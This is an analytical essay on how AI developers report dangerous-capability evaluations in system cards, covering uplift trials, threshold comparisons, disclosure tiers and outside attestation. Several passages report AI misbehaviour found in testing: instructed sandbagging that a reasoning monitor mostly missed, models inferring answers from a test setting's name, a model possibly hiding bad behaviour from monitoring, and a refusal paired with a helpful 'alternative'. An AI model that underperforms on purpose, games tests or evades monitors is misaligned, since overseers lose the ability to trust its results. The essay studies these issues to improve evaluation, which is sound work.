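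Kelly and colleagues recommend a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims instead of the usual 0.05. This makes false positives rarer but false negatives more common. Hong and colleagues' plan, which had 90% power under their own test, would have had only about 54% under a two-sided test at the stricter level. The stricter level is sensible when a company claims that its model makes programmers more productive, but it is a bad choice when a company wants to claim that its model is harmless, unless readers look at the upper bound on the effect and ignore whether the result is significant.

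### Are adequate trials too slow and expensive?

Developers can object that they release models every few months and can't run a large trial each time. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed Anthropic as the only one of seven developers that had reported a human uplift trial.

Trials like this are expensive and slow. Hong and colleagues' participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, for a total of more than 22,000 paid hours. A trial able to detect a doubling would have needed about four times as many. Their paper came out six months after the last session, and by then the developers had released newer models.

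Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running them in the summer of 2025. The interviewees support much of the objection. One pointed out that when reviewers ask about a newer model, researchers can't just rerun the study as they would a benchmark, because they have to recruit new people. Another noticed during preparations for a study that the model had started refusing more requests, and the earlier version was no longer available. People also get better at using AI, so a trial can understate what the same people would manage six months later.

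The studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants in total. Anthropic's planning trial would have needed about 110 in each group to show that an uplift of 2.5 times was really below 2.8, even on the most favourable reading of "±". So a typical study is too small when the result is near the threshold, though it may be large enough when the result is far away.

These interviews can't establish what adequate statistical power would require. Paskov and colleagues left statistical validity out of their analysis because interviewees mostly described other problems, such as choosing realistic tasks and keeping the control group from using AI. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the paper contains little about what release schedules allow.

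The objection is convincing against requiring a large laboratory trial for every model, but much weaker against a few large trials that several companies share. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI companies, helped pay for Hong and colleagues' study, so such arrangements are possible. Written trials are also far quicker. Anthropic's participants needed two days at most, and recruiting 100 people for two days is a modest expense for a company of that size. Researchers can also get more information from the same number of people by measuring their progress through a task's steps, fixed in advance.

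Lack of time also doesn't excuse poor reporting, because the basic details of a study take only minutes to write down. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that system cards often omit whether participants had a day or a week, and whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned something in depth.

If a developer can't run an adequate trial before release, it should treat the dangerous capability as not ruled out and choose its safeguards accordingly, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. A developer that wanted looser safeguards would then have a reason to pay for a larger study.

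## Comparisons with earlier evaluations and the risk conclusions drawn

Developers release models faster than they can run large studies, so they often argue from what they know about an older model. A system card can conclude that a model poses little risk on either absolute or relative grounds. In an absolute claim, the developer argues that the model scored below some threshold and so lacks the dangerous capability. In a relative claim, the developer argues that the model adds little risk because it is little more capable than its predecessor, which the developer judged safe enough to release.

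### Where each claim can fail

An absolute claim is justified only if the test measures something an attacker would need, the threshold is no higher than the level where real danger starts, and the score reflects what the model can do.

OpenAI admits in its card for GPT-6 Astra that it has trouble setting the threshold. It provisionally chose 0.60 as the threshold for a test of predicting how small changes affect a human protein, after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It also treats every score as a lower bound, because better prompting, further training or longer runs could bring out more ability.

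A model might underperform on purpose. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and to hide it. A monitor that read Astra's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that deliberately underperformed in its real tests. Astra was following instructions, so the result isn't evidence that it did this in its own real tests.

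A relative claim, such as that a new model is no more dangerous than its predecessor, is attractive because it needs no threshold. But someone must have established that the predecessor was safe, and the developer must have tested both models in the same way, on a test that can still tell them apart. The comparison must also cover the dangerous ability itself, because a model can be worse than its predecessor at mathematics and still be better at virology.

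Anthropic's 2026 system cards compare models with one another, and some of these comparisons are stronger than others. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 does not cross its threshold for automating AI research, and noted that the model was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This comparison is fairly strong because it covers each test separately. Anthropic says only that Claude Opus 5 is not more capable "overall" than Claude Fable 5, so Opus 5 could still be better at something dangerous.

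### How small steps add up

The ratcheting effect that McCaslin and colleagues warn about is worse when tests are noisy. Suppose a developer uses a test with 200 questions and treats a new model as equivalent to the last one unless the difference is statistically significant. If it compares the two scores as independent results, a difference of less than about nine points won't be significant. The developer then releases six models in a row:

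| Model | Score | Significantly better than the previous model? | Significantly better than the first model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | – | – |
| 2 | 38% | No | No |
| 3 | 46% | No | Yes |
| 4 | 54% | No | Yes |
| 5 | 62% | No | Yes |
| 6 | 70% | No | Yes |

If the danger level is 50%, the fourth model crosses it. Yet the developer can truthfully write in each card that the new model showed no significant improvement over its predecessor.

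As the last column suggests, a developer can remedy this by comparing each new model with the last one that received a full absolute assessment, and requiring a new assessment once the total change exceeds a fixed limit. Anthropic does something similar when it compares a smaller model with its most capable one. In May 2026, for example, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model. But such a comparison only works if the most capable model's assessment was sound.

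### What has to match

Two scores are comparable only if the tests were alike in at least six respects. Where they weren't, the developer should disclose the difference and, if possible, estimate how much it matters.

| What must match | How a mismatch can mislead | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | An easier set of questions looks like a better model | Reed and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google used an early variant of the Virology Capabilities Test with slightly different questions |
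| Answer format | A harder format hides progress, and an easy one can hide differences | The single-answer and multiple-answer versions of the same test |
| Scoring | A change in the rules looks like a change in ability | OpenAI updated its scoring of ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, which slightly raised scores |
| Model version | The developer may have tested a weaker model than it released | OpenAI warns that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched |
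| Active safeguards | Refusals look like ignorance | Astra scored 63% on one biology test, or 90% if refusals count as correct |
| Elicitation effort | More time, tools or attempts look like more ability | Anthropic corrected a passage in its Opus 4.8 card from a limit of one million tokens (word fragments) to an unlimited budget |

Elicitation can affect a score as much as a new model does. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, the same model averages 47.3% under standard conditions and 52.6% with extra supporting software. It gets 63.7% when it also has more computing time and is scored on the best of five attempts. A developer that tested last year's model with more generous elicitation than this year's could report a decline of several points even though the model had improved. At a minimum, McCaslin and colleagues want the card to describe the prompts, the tools and how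 the developer sampled answers. For full credit, the card must also give details such as the limits on time and computing.

They also want developers to state whether they tested the exact model they released and which safeguards were active. Developers that tested only an earlier version should estimate how much less capable it was than the released one. A test with safeguards shows what an ordinary user would get, while one with reduced safeguards is closer to what a determined attacker might get by bypassing them.

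Removing a model's safeguards doesn't always raise its score, because the extra training can damage other abilities. On the protein test, Astra scored 0.40 in its normal form and 0.35 in a "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI trains not to refuse. On a test of predicting how well certain viruses enter cells, the helpful-only version scored slightly higher, at 0.45 against 0.42. Testing both versions and reporting the higher score is sensible, and OpenAI did this for the protein test.

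Evaluators can treat refusals in at least three ways: count them as wrong, count them as correct, or leave them out. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Astra answered 55.8% of the questions correctly, or 63.1% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct. If both figures come from the same runs, the model refused about 7% of the questions, and leaving those out would give about 60%. SecureBio, which leaves refusals out, got 57.8% for a pre-release version. Anthropic's September card gives a score of 0.58 on what is probably the same test. Readers can't tell from these figures which company's model has more knowledge of virology.

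### One test, two formats

A claim about how a model compares with its predecessor can fail even when the developer is open about its method. OpenAI's card reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the single-answer version of the Virology Capabilities Test, but SecureBio measured a rise from 35% for o1 to 44% for o3 on the harder multiple-answer version.

The harder version has 322 questions. If we treat the scores as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the nine-point difference is about 1.5 to 16.5 points, so o3 was probably better, though it isn't clear by how much.

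Scores on the easier version may have reached a ceiling, as Reed and colleagues suggest, but 59% would be a strangely low ceiling, and chance may have contributed. If that version also had about 300 questions, two equal scores would be compatible with a real difference of up to eight points in either direction. "No improvement" is a null result and needs a confidence interval, just as a null result from a laboratory trial does.

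The change of format can also mislead people who compare cards from different years. OpenAI has since adopted the harder, multiple-answer version. SecureBio's own results on that version rose from 44% to 57.8%, but someone who compared only the headline scores, 59% for o3 in April 2025 and 55.8% for Astra in September 2026, might think that OpenAI's models had got slightly worse at virology.

The meaning of a threshold can also change. OpenAI's reference score for its open-answer version of ProtocolQA, the test on laboratory protocols, has stayed at 54%, but the o3 card presented it as the experts' consensus score, while the Astra card describes it as the performance of an expert at the 80th percentile. The two may coincide, but readers would want to know whether they do.

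### METR's correction

METR offers a good example of how to disclose a revision. It calculates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) explains that METR had made a mistake with regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following noise too closely. Fixing the mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but changed earlier models' results less.

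This unevenness matters for relative claims. Suppose METR had published a time horizon of 100 minutes for a model before the fix, and the corrected figure is 80. The model's successor, tested after the fix, also gets 100 minutes. The published figures show no progress, but the successor's time horizon is 25% longer. Because METR disclosed the cause, direction and approximate size of the error, readers know not to mix old and new figures.

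METR had already expanded its task set in January, from 170 tasks to 228, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The number of tasks that take eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the time-horizon estimate to 2.3 times. METR also disclosed that it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest, and that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks.

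A 20% correction is small compared with an interval that wide. But this mistake affected recent models as a group and so distorted the trend, whereas random error can push one model's figure up and another's down. *Time horizon limitations* (2026), written by one of the main contributors to METR's work, says that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that METR's test fails to separate models that obviously differ. Its example is GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months apart but have substantially overlapping intervals. This somewhat overstates the problem, because two intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant, and a direct comparison on the same tasks would usually be more sensitive. The criticism is still fair for models released a few months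 apart, which is the comparison system cards normally contain. The problem is likely to grow, since METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated.

### Rule-out thresholds and what would change the conclusion

A rule-out threshold is a score below which the developer concludes that a dangerous capability is absent, and a rule-in threshold is a score above which the developer concludes that it is present. The two thresholds need different tests. Someone who can't tell a brake cable from a chain almost certainly can't rebuild a bicycle, so an easy quiz can rule the skill out. But someone could get a perfect score on the quiz and still be unable to rebuild a bicycle, so to rule the skill in, you would have to watch them do it.

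In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. If a model scores below 60%, the developer treats this as strong evidence that it lacks expert-level skill, because the test is much easier than helping in a real laboratory. A score of 60% or more is only minor evidence that the model has the skill, and the developer then runs further tests. For full credit, a system card must give such score ranges, justify them and state whether the developer chose them before running the test.

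As models improve, they pass the easy tests, and developers must rely on harder ones that are more difficult to interpret. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, notes that version 3.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy puts less emphasis on rule-in and rule-out thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic made judgement calls in concluding that catastrophic risks remained low, because the model had saturated many of the tests.

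An overall assessment can be reasonable, but outsiders need to know what would have changed it. This is a falsification condition, and it usually has to cover several tests at once. OpenAI's four biology tests for its High threshold show why thresholds for individual tests are not enough:

| Test | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
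| ProtocolQA, open answers | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

OpenAI counts three of the four tests as above the threshold and treats Astra as High. Without the adjustment for refusals, only two would have been above it. OpenAI also thinks the last two tests may be saturated and is considering retiring them, which would leave one test on each side of the threshold. But it gives no rule for how many tests must be above the threshold, so readers can't tell whether either change could have affected the classification.

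Reed and colleagues found a similar gap in 2025. Anthropic had given thresholds for individual tests but hadn't explained how they combined. McCaslin and colleagues give an example of what a developer could write instead, in which a company raises its risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model beats the average expert on two or more benchmarks, and another is that it raises novices' success rate by at least 30 percentage points.

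The company also sends these conditions to the British and American government AI institutes before it runs the tests. This pre-registration makes it harder for a developer to dismiss an unwelcome result afterwards. Without it, a developer that saw a score of 65% could point to weaknesses in the test and set the threshold at 70%. Those weaknesses may be real, but the developer would probably not have looked for them if the score had been 40%.

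Reed and colleagues ask developers only for an indicative set of results that would suggest a substantially higher risk than expected. They accept the possible objection that the science is young and a rigid rule would sometimes give the wrong answer, and developers could still depart from the set if they explained why. This seems a modest request, since OpenAI already has thresholds for individual biology tests and would only need to add a sentence on how it combines them.

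### Time to think and room to disagree

McCaslin and colleagues want the system card to state how long the relevant staff had to interpret the results before release. They ask for this because staff had only days or hours in some past releases, and even good evidence is of little use without time to consider it. In their example, the team has two weeks, followed by another ten days before launch. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section called "On evaluation integrity under time pressure", so at least one company considers time pressure worth reporting publicly.

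OpenAI announced on August 7 that Astra's cyber capabilities might be Critical, concluded on September 1 that they were, and released the model on September 3. Staff therefore had nearly four weeks between the first warning and the release, although the public can't tell when the last test results came in.

McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to report notable uncertainties and disagreements. For example, a developer might write in the system card that two of seven reviewers, who gave more weight to the red-teaming, thought the model had crossed the threshold. Readers would learn much more from this than from "we judge that the threshold has not been crossed", and the developer wouldn't need to identify anyone. However, staff may argue less freely if they expect their disagreements to become public. Developers could limit this effect by reporting only the number of dissenters and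 their main reason.

### OpenAI's Critical designation for GPT-6 Astra

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it has either of two capabilities. The first is finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws (zero-days) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. The second is devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains the designation mainly in terms of the first.

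The most direct evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a widely used browser. The experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections and asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours. OpenAI withholds the names of both products because some systems may still be vulnerable.

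Two products may not count as "many". The security company Irregular tested Astra independently, and Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, including attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular's results may differ from OpenAI's because of the targets or because of elicitation, since OpenAI used a very high reasoning setting and let Astra run up to 64 subagents. On a strict reading of the definition, one could argue that Astra falls just short of Critical. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the findings that support this argument.

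It is only partly clear what would have changed OpenAI's conclusion. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) set out the same definition of Critical on August 7, more than three weeks before the company reached its conclusion. This works as a kind of pre-registration, because OpenAI couldn't quietly redefine Critical once it had the results. But OpenAI describes indicative thresholds only for its biology benchmarks, not for its cyber benchmarks. Presumably the designation would have been much harder to justify if Astra had failed against both the browser and the operating system.

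OpenAI compares Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated High. In a test modelled on OpenAI's internal systems, Astra beat 10 of 22 targets and Sol beat one. Such comparisons can show a jump in ability, but not where Critical begins. They also need careful interpretation. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a version with 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol on this version, and also found two new flaws.

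For biology, OpenAI drew the opposite conclusion about Critical, and its comparisons with Sol are reassuring except on the protein test. On a test of predicting how well variants of a harmless virus assemble, Astra scored 0.528 and Sol 0.529, against an indicative threshold of 0.600. On the protein test, the score rose from 0.30 to 0.40, and two more increases of that size would reach the threshold of 0.60. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers for forecasts of this kind, so that others have time to prepare. OpenAI does say that it is beginning to prepare for models that cross the threshold.

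Sol's 7.6% and Astra's 0% on an older biology test are not reliable evidence of a decline in capability. OpenAI had found that some intermediate versions of the model could infer the number of correct answers from the name of a setting in the test environment. OpenAI published the result one last time, explained the flaw and retired the test.

### Anthropic's line between CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic has treated several models in 2026, including Claude Opus 5, as having CB-1 capabilities (known chemical and biological weapons) but not CB-2 capabilities (novel ones).

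The CB-2 half of this conclusion has become harder to defend. In *Claude Fable 5*, the system card for that model and Mythos 5, Anthropic called its decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic was candid about its uncertainty, but that uncertainty makes it more important to know what the missing piece of evidence was.

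The definition of CB-2 also changed, in what Anthropic calls a clarification. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks companies' published documents, Anthropic previously described the threshold in terms of helping expert-backed teams with moderate resources. Since version 3.3 of its policy, a model meets the threshold only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

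The new wording looks harder to meet, because a model could save a capable team months of work without being able to replace a leading specialist. It is unclear whether Mythos 5, given what Anthropic believes it can do for well-resourced attackers, would have met the old wording. "Not CB-2" may mean different things in cards from before and after the change, so each card should state which definition it uses.

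The evidence is hard to compare across models. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic depends on labor-intensive evaluations. As far as the reviewers know, the newest automated test for CB-2 dates from the Opus 4.8 card in May 2026. Human exercises are probably the better guide to whether a model can replace a specialist. But, as with uplift studies, a developer can't rerun them exactly, so a small difference between two models' results means little.

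Thezvi's complaint about the November models, which concerned what would have changed the conclusion, applies to the whole series, and the new definition gives only a rough answer. If an exercise showed that generalists with the model could match world-leading specialists at every stage, Anthropic would presumably have to conclude that the model had reached CB-2. It is much less clear what should happen if they matched the specialists at most stages but not all.

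Anthropic's argument relies more on earlier models than OpenAI's does. Anthropic compares Opus 5 with Fable 5 to argue that the risk of misaligned behaviour is very low. The same reasoning would be weaker for weapons, because Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, was uncertain. If that judgement was wrong, showing that a new model is no more capable than Mythos 5 would not show that its risk is low. The comparison is also complicated by safeguards, since Fable 5 has stricter filters than Mythos 5. A developer that wants to compare the abilities of two models should test both without filters.

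### When a developer decides to be cautious

A developer can also apply safeguards before it knows whether they are necessary. On August 7, after a few days of tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It tightened its security, monitored every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work that didn't meet the new requirements. Anthropic had made a similar decision about Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

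This reverses the burden of proof, because the developer now has to show that the model is safe before removing safeguards, rather than show that it is dangerous before applying them. Weak evidence is enough to apply safeguards, which helps when good studies take months. However, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

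A developer that makes a precautionary designation needs less evidence about whether the model has reached that threshold, but more evidence about its safeguards, because the case for release then depends on them. The designation also doesn't show whether the model has reached the next threshold. OpenAI can treat Astra as High in biology without proving that it is, but it needs good tests to show that Astra isn't Critical. Anthropic is in the same position with CB-1 and CB-2.

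gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk* argues that this arrangement is biased towards concluding that a model has not crossed a threshold, and proposes intermediate warning levels. There is something to this, since a developer with unclear evidence can keep the lower classification by default. The article also notes, however, that Anthropic introduced protective measures in response to both thresholds. If those measures are strong enough, the classification matters less for safety, although a reader who sees only "not CB-2" may be more reassured than Anthropic is.

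Precaution can also weaken the incentive to find out more. Once a model has the High label, a better study would cost the developer money and probably leave the safeguards unchanged. The label covers everything from a model that barely helps novices to one that helps them enormously, and outsiders can't tell where a given model falls in that range. OpenAI partly addresses this by stating that laboratory uplift studies might eventually change Astra's biology classification. It could also state how small the upper bound on uplift would have to be for the classification to change, and when it expects to have the results.

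## What may be withheld, and who checks it

Some of the evidence behind a risk conclusion is too dangerous to publish, and some is valuable to competitors. Developers have four main reasons for keeping details out of a system card, and each justifies withholding less than it first seems to.

### Four reasons for secrecy

The most serious reason to withhold information is an information hazard, the risk that publishing a true fact helps someone cause harm. McCaslin and colleagues give as examples detailed information on how to acquire chemical or biological weapons, how to complete critical steps of an attack, and little-known facts about specific pathogens. A full threat model could contain all of these, because it explains which route an attacker would take and where they would probably get stuck. An answer key could too, because it lists ways past those obstacles. But reporting that three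 microbiologists graded the answers to 48 questions wouldn't help anyone make a weapon.

Reports can also draw attention to weak points. The Frontier Model Forum warns that reports may make more people aware of how to misuse AI, and advises against singling out models that readily produce harmful information and lack adequate safeguards. This is a good reason to withhold details of a weakness that the developer hasn't fixed, but not to leave out a sample size, because announcing that a model may help people make biological weapons already draws attention to the potential for misuse.

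A third worry is that test questions will leak into training data. This is a reason to withhold the questions and answers, but not facts about them, such as how many there are or who wrote them. An outside evaluator may also withhold material from the developer to prevent such leaks. SecureBio explains in its published principles for assessing models that it doesn't give companies the solutions to its private tests and reports only summary scores, so that they can't train for particular tasks. It also keeps a set of questions that it shares with nobody. If a model does much better on the shared questions than on the secret ones, SecureBio has reason to suspect a leak.

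Trade secrets are the hardest reason for outsiders to assess. They plausibly cover training data and the software a developer builds around a model, but hardly a grader's qualifications. A developer may also find it more respectable to cite security than competition. Readers could better judge an omission if the card stated which of the four reasons applied.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

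In March 2025, the Forum sorted information from biological evaluations into three tiers. The first is for the public. The second is for "trusted networks", which include government agencies, selected researchers and other AI developers. The third is for the few parties that need the information to prevent harm, such as the developer and sometimes a government agency.

The table sorts the disclosures discussed so far into these tiers and compares them with STREAM. The Forum doesn't name every item, so a few placements are judgement calls.

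| Disclosure | Forum's tier | What STREAM asks for in the card |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions, graders and participants | Public | All of these |
| Experts' backgrounds and scores | Public, with backgrounds in general terms if results are sensitive | Fields, qualifications, recruitment and scores |
| Sample question | Public, with hazardous parts removed | The same |
| Statistical power and other limitations | Public | Uncertainty measures and major limitations |
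| Threat model | Trusted networks, if fully specified | Type of attacker, means of attack and relevant capabilities |
| Elicitation | Trusted networks, except for general principles and effort | Prompts, tools, extra training, and limits on time and computing |
| Interpretation of results | Trusted networks, except for main findings and overall risk level | Reasons, what would have changed the conclusion, forecasts, time available and disagreements |
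| Full set of private questions | Private | Only its size, its format and a sample |
| A working way around the safeguards | Private until fixed, or for a set period such as 12 months | Only how hard the testers tried to find one |

Most of the details that the auditors found missing from the 2025 system cards belong in the public tier or could appear there in general terms. The companies that left them out are members of the Forum, so they can't easily argue that publishing a redacted sample question would be irresponsible.

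The Forum describes its approach as precautionary and wants information to spread further only when there is high confidence that this won't create a hazard. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* instead defaults to maximising transparency. According to a summary by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, the Canadian institute would still withhold hazardous datasets and details of how to bypass safeguards. Both approaches would therefore withhold clearly hazardous information and share clearly harmless information. They differ on details that can't be shown to be either harmful or harmless, such as a rough description of the software a model used in a test. The Forum's default would keep these from the public, while the Canadian one would publish them.

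### Where the Forum and STREAM disagree

STREAM calls for the card to describe elicitation in detail, whereas the Forum would make public only general principles, such as the use of tools, and estimates of effort, such as hours spent. The Forum acknowledges that many experts wanted full public disclosure but says there wasn't enough consensus for it.

Separating the details that help readers from those that help attackers resolves part of this disagreement. Readers need to know whether a model had one attempt or five, and attackers learn almost nothing from that. A prompt that reliably defeats a model's safeguards helps attackers but tells readers little, and STREAM lets developers withhold it. The Forum's tier for elicitation seems too broad because it groups both kinds of detail together.

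The Forum's caution about interpretation has some basis. If a developer wrote that it would have raised its risk rating if the model had solved the fourth step of a protocol, attackers would learn that the fourth step is the hard one. But the developer could write that three of five conditions would be enough to raise the rating, and describe the sensitive condition only in general terms. Knowing that staff had two weeks to consider the results doesn't help an attacker. STREAM's position is better, because the public can't check a risk level when that is all they see.

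Researchers have sometimes published more detail than the tiers call for. The Forum recommends keeping the detailed methods of uplift studies private or within trusted networks, yet it helped fund Active Site's laboratory trial, whose published report gives the sample size, assumptions and tasks. Publishing these details was safe partly because participants worked with harmless materials.

### Claims that a model can't do something

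The Forum also reports that some experts argue developers should disclose more when they claim a model lacks a dangerous capability than when they say it has one. If the model lacks the capability, describing how it failed should reveal little dangerous information. Outsiders also need the details to check the claim, since a model may score badly only because the developer tested it badly. But if a model has crossed a threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little more than the overall risk level.

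Anthropic's recent system cards contain an admission about known weapons (CB-1) and a denial about novel ones (CB-2). On this argument, Anthropic should be more open about its evidence on CB-2 than on CB-1, but readers lack a clear account of what would have changed the CB-2 conclusion.

The argument works better for a test's methods than for its content. A question about a novel weapon can be hazardous even if the model answers it wrongly, and once published, it will still be public when a more capable model arrives six months later. This objection doesn't apply to sample sizes, computing budgets or the upper bound on a model's effect.

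The other half of the argument is less convincing. If developers didn't have to explain their tests once a model crossed a threshold, they could publish less by giving the model a precautionary "High" label.

### How an attestation works

An attestation lets a developer withhold a detail without asking readers to take it entirely on trust. Under STREAM, it works roughly as follows:

1. The developer leaves a sensitive detail out of the card.
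2. It gives that detail to an independent party, such as a government AI institute.
3. It confirms in the card that it has shared this specific information.
4. The independent party provides a statement about the information, which the developer includes in the card.

This need not add much work. Reed and colleagues note that several developers already share many details of their evaluations with outside organisations, so these developers would mainly need to add the public statement.

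What a reader can infer depends on the wording. Suppose a developer withholds the 50 questions in its test on growing yeast. The attester could sign any of these statements:

- "We received the 50 questions." The reader learns that they exist.
- "We read all 50 questions, and the card describes them accurately." The reader can now rely on the description.
- "We read all 50 questions and consider them a fair test of whether the model can help a beginner." The reader also has an expert opinion on the quality of the test.

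When a developer can demonstrate the rigour of its elicitation only by disclosing sensitive details, McCaslin and colleagues ask for something like the third statement, with the attestation covering the rigour itself. None of the three statements means that the model is safe.

### An attester with four days and a slide deck

Suppose the developer hires a consultancy, gives it four days and sends it only a slide deck of average scores. The consultancy signs a statement that it "reviewed the biological evaluations and found them consistent with the system card". The statement may be true, but it shows only that two of the developer's documents agree. The consultancy couldn't have noticed an omitted test, a software fault that lowered the scores, or careless grading.

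Of the consultancy's three handicaps, seeing only summaries is the worst. Suppose the developer had instead handed over all 2,000 graded answers, and the graders had made serious mistakes on 5% of them. If the consultancy checks 60 answers at random, the probability that it sees at least one of the mistakes is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

At eight minutes per answer, this takes one expert eight hours. An attester with the raw material can therefore do some useful checks in four days, but a year wouldn't be enough with only the slides. Four days is too short to run an uplift study or seriously try to improve the elicitation, so the attester should limit its statement to what it checked.

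Payment is harder to deal with, because assessments need funding. SecureBio accepts money from companies to cover the cost of some assessments, but never on terms that depend on the results. It also promises to disclose in every public report whether it received funding. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund for independent assessments, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first money. Assessors would then have less to fear from displeasing one company. But the Forum's members are AI companies, so the industry could still influence how much scrutiny it paid for unless someone else controlled the fund.

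### METR's non-disclosure agreement

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is a real case with a different weakness. METR had much better access than the imaginary consultancy. OpenAI let it use both the final model and a version without safeguards, and read the model's raw written reasoning. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post.

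METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions because of this check. METR was also free to publish anything based only on information that is now public. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

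A developer's right to block publication can make models look safer than they are. Suppose outside evaluators assess ten models and find serious problems in four, and the developers block three of those four reports. Only one of the seven published reports then describes a serious problem, so readers would estimate the rate at about 14% when it is actually 40%. There is no sign that OpenAI blocked anything here, and METR's report was far from flattering. Evaluators could still reduce the risk by announcing each assessment when it begins, so that people notice if no report follows.

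### How independent evaluators now work

SecureBio belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators that developed a standard called AEF-1. SecureBio helped write the standard and has published how it applies it:

- It asks for a version of the model close to the one the public will get, and another without safety filters or safety training. If its access was inadequate, it says so publicly.
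- It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the text of its reports.
- Developers see a report before publication and can identify confidential business information for redaction, but they can't remove unfavourable results.
- If SecureBio redacts something, it states whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.

The last rule is especially useful because a reader who finds a blacked-out paragraph in a system card currently has to guess whether it matters. Developers could copy the rule with almost no effort.

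SecureBio also publishes its own reports alongside the developer's, so that the developer can't quote its findings out of context. For its report on GPT-5.5, SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions from April 2 to April 9, 2026, and three of its experts spent about 22 hours questioning them by hand. On one protein-design planning task, the model included a refusal in every run but still earned points, because it then suggested an "alternative" that met many of the original goals. A system card that gave only the refusal rate would have made the model look safer than it was.

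SecureBio also acknowledged in the report that it hadn't systematically tested whether a determined user could get around the safeguards, so it didn't claim that they were robust. A week of testing can support a report like this, as long as the evaluator's conclusions don't go beyond what it tested.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* is a good example of selective disclosure. A version of the model without safeguards found a way past a commercial DNA-screening system on most attempts. SecureBio's public summary reports this result and says that the method was already known and would be inconvenient for an attacker. It doesn't describe the method, so readers can learn what the model could do without the summary giving attackers instructions. The version OpenAI planned to launch refused the task.

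Separate reports also let readers check a developer's more general claims. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on July 9, treats Sol as High capability in biology and chemistry and calls the safeguards for the launch OpenAI's "most robust yet". After Sol's limited release in June, SecureBio found that the model answered 99% of safe biology prompts but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best models refused over 90%. Both statements can be true, because "most robust yet" compares the safeguards only with OpenAI's earlier ones. OpenAI may also have strengthened the safeguards between the limited release and the card's publication.

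### From testing models to auditing companies

Even a good outside test covers only what the evaluator can see. METR points out that a model that seems to behave better might just have learned to hide its bad behaviour from the developer's monitoring. METR argues that conventional pre-release tests cannot rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent auditors that kind of access. Auditors would check a company's safety and security claims against non-public evidence, such as training processes, decision records and interviews with staff. They would also assess the company as a whole, including models it uses only internally. To protect secrets, a company could show its most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team on its own premises.

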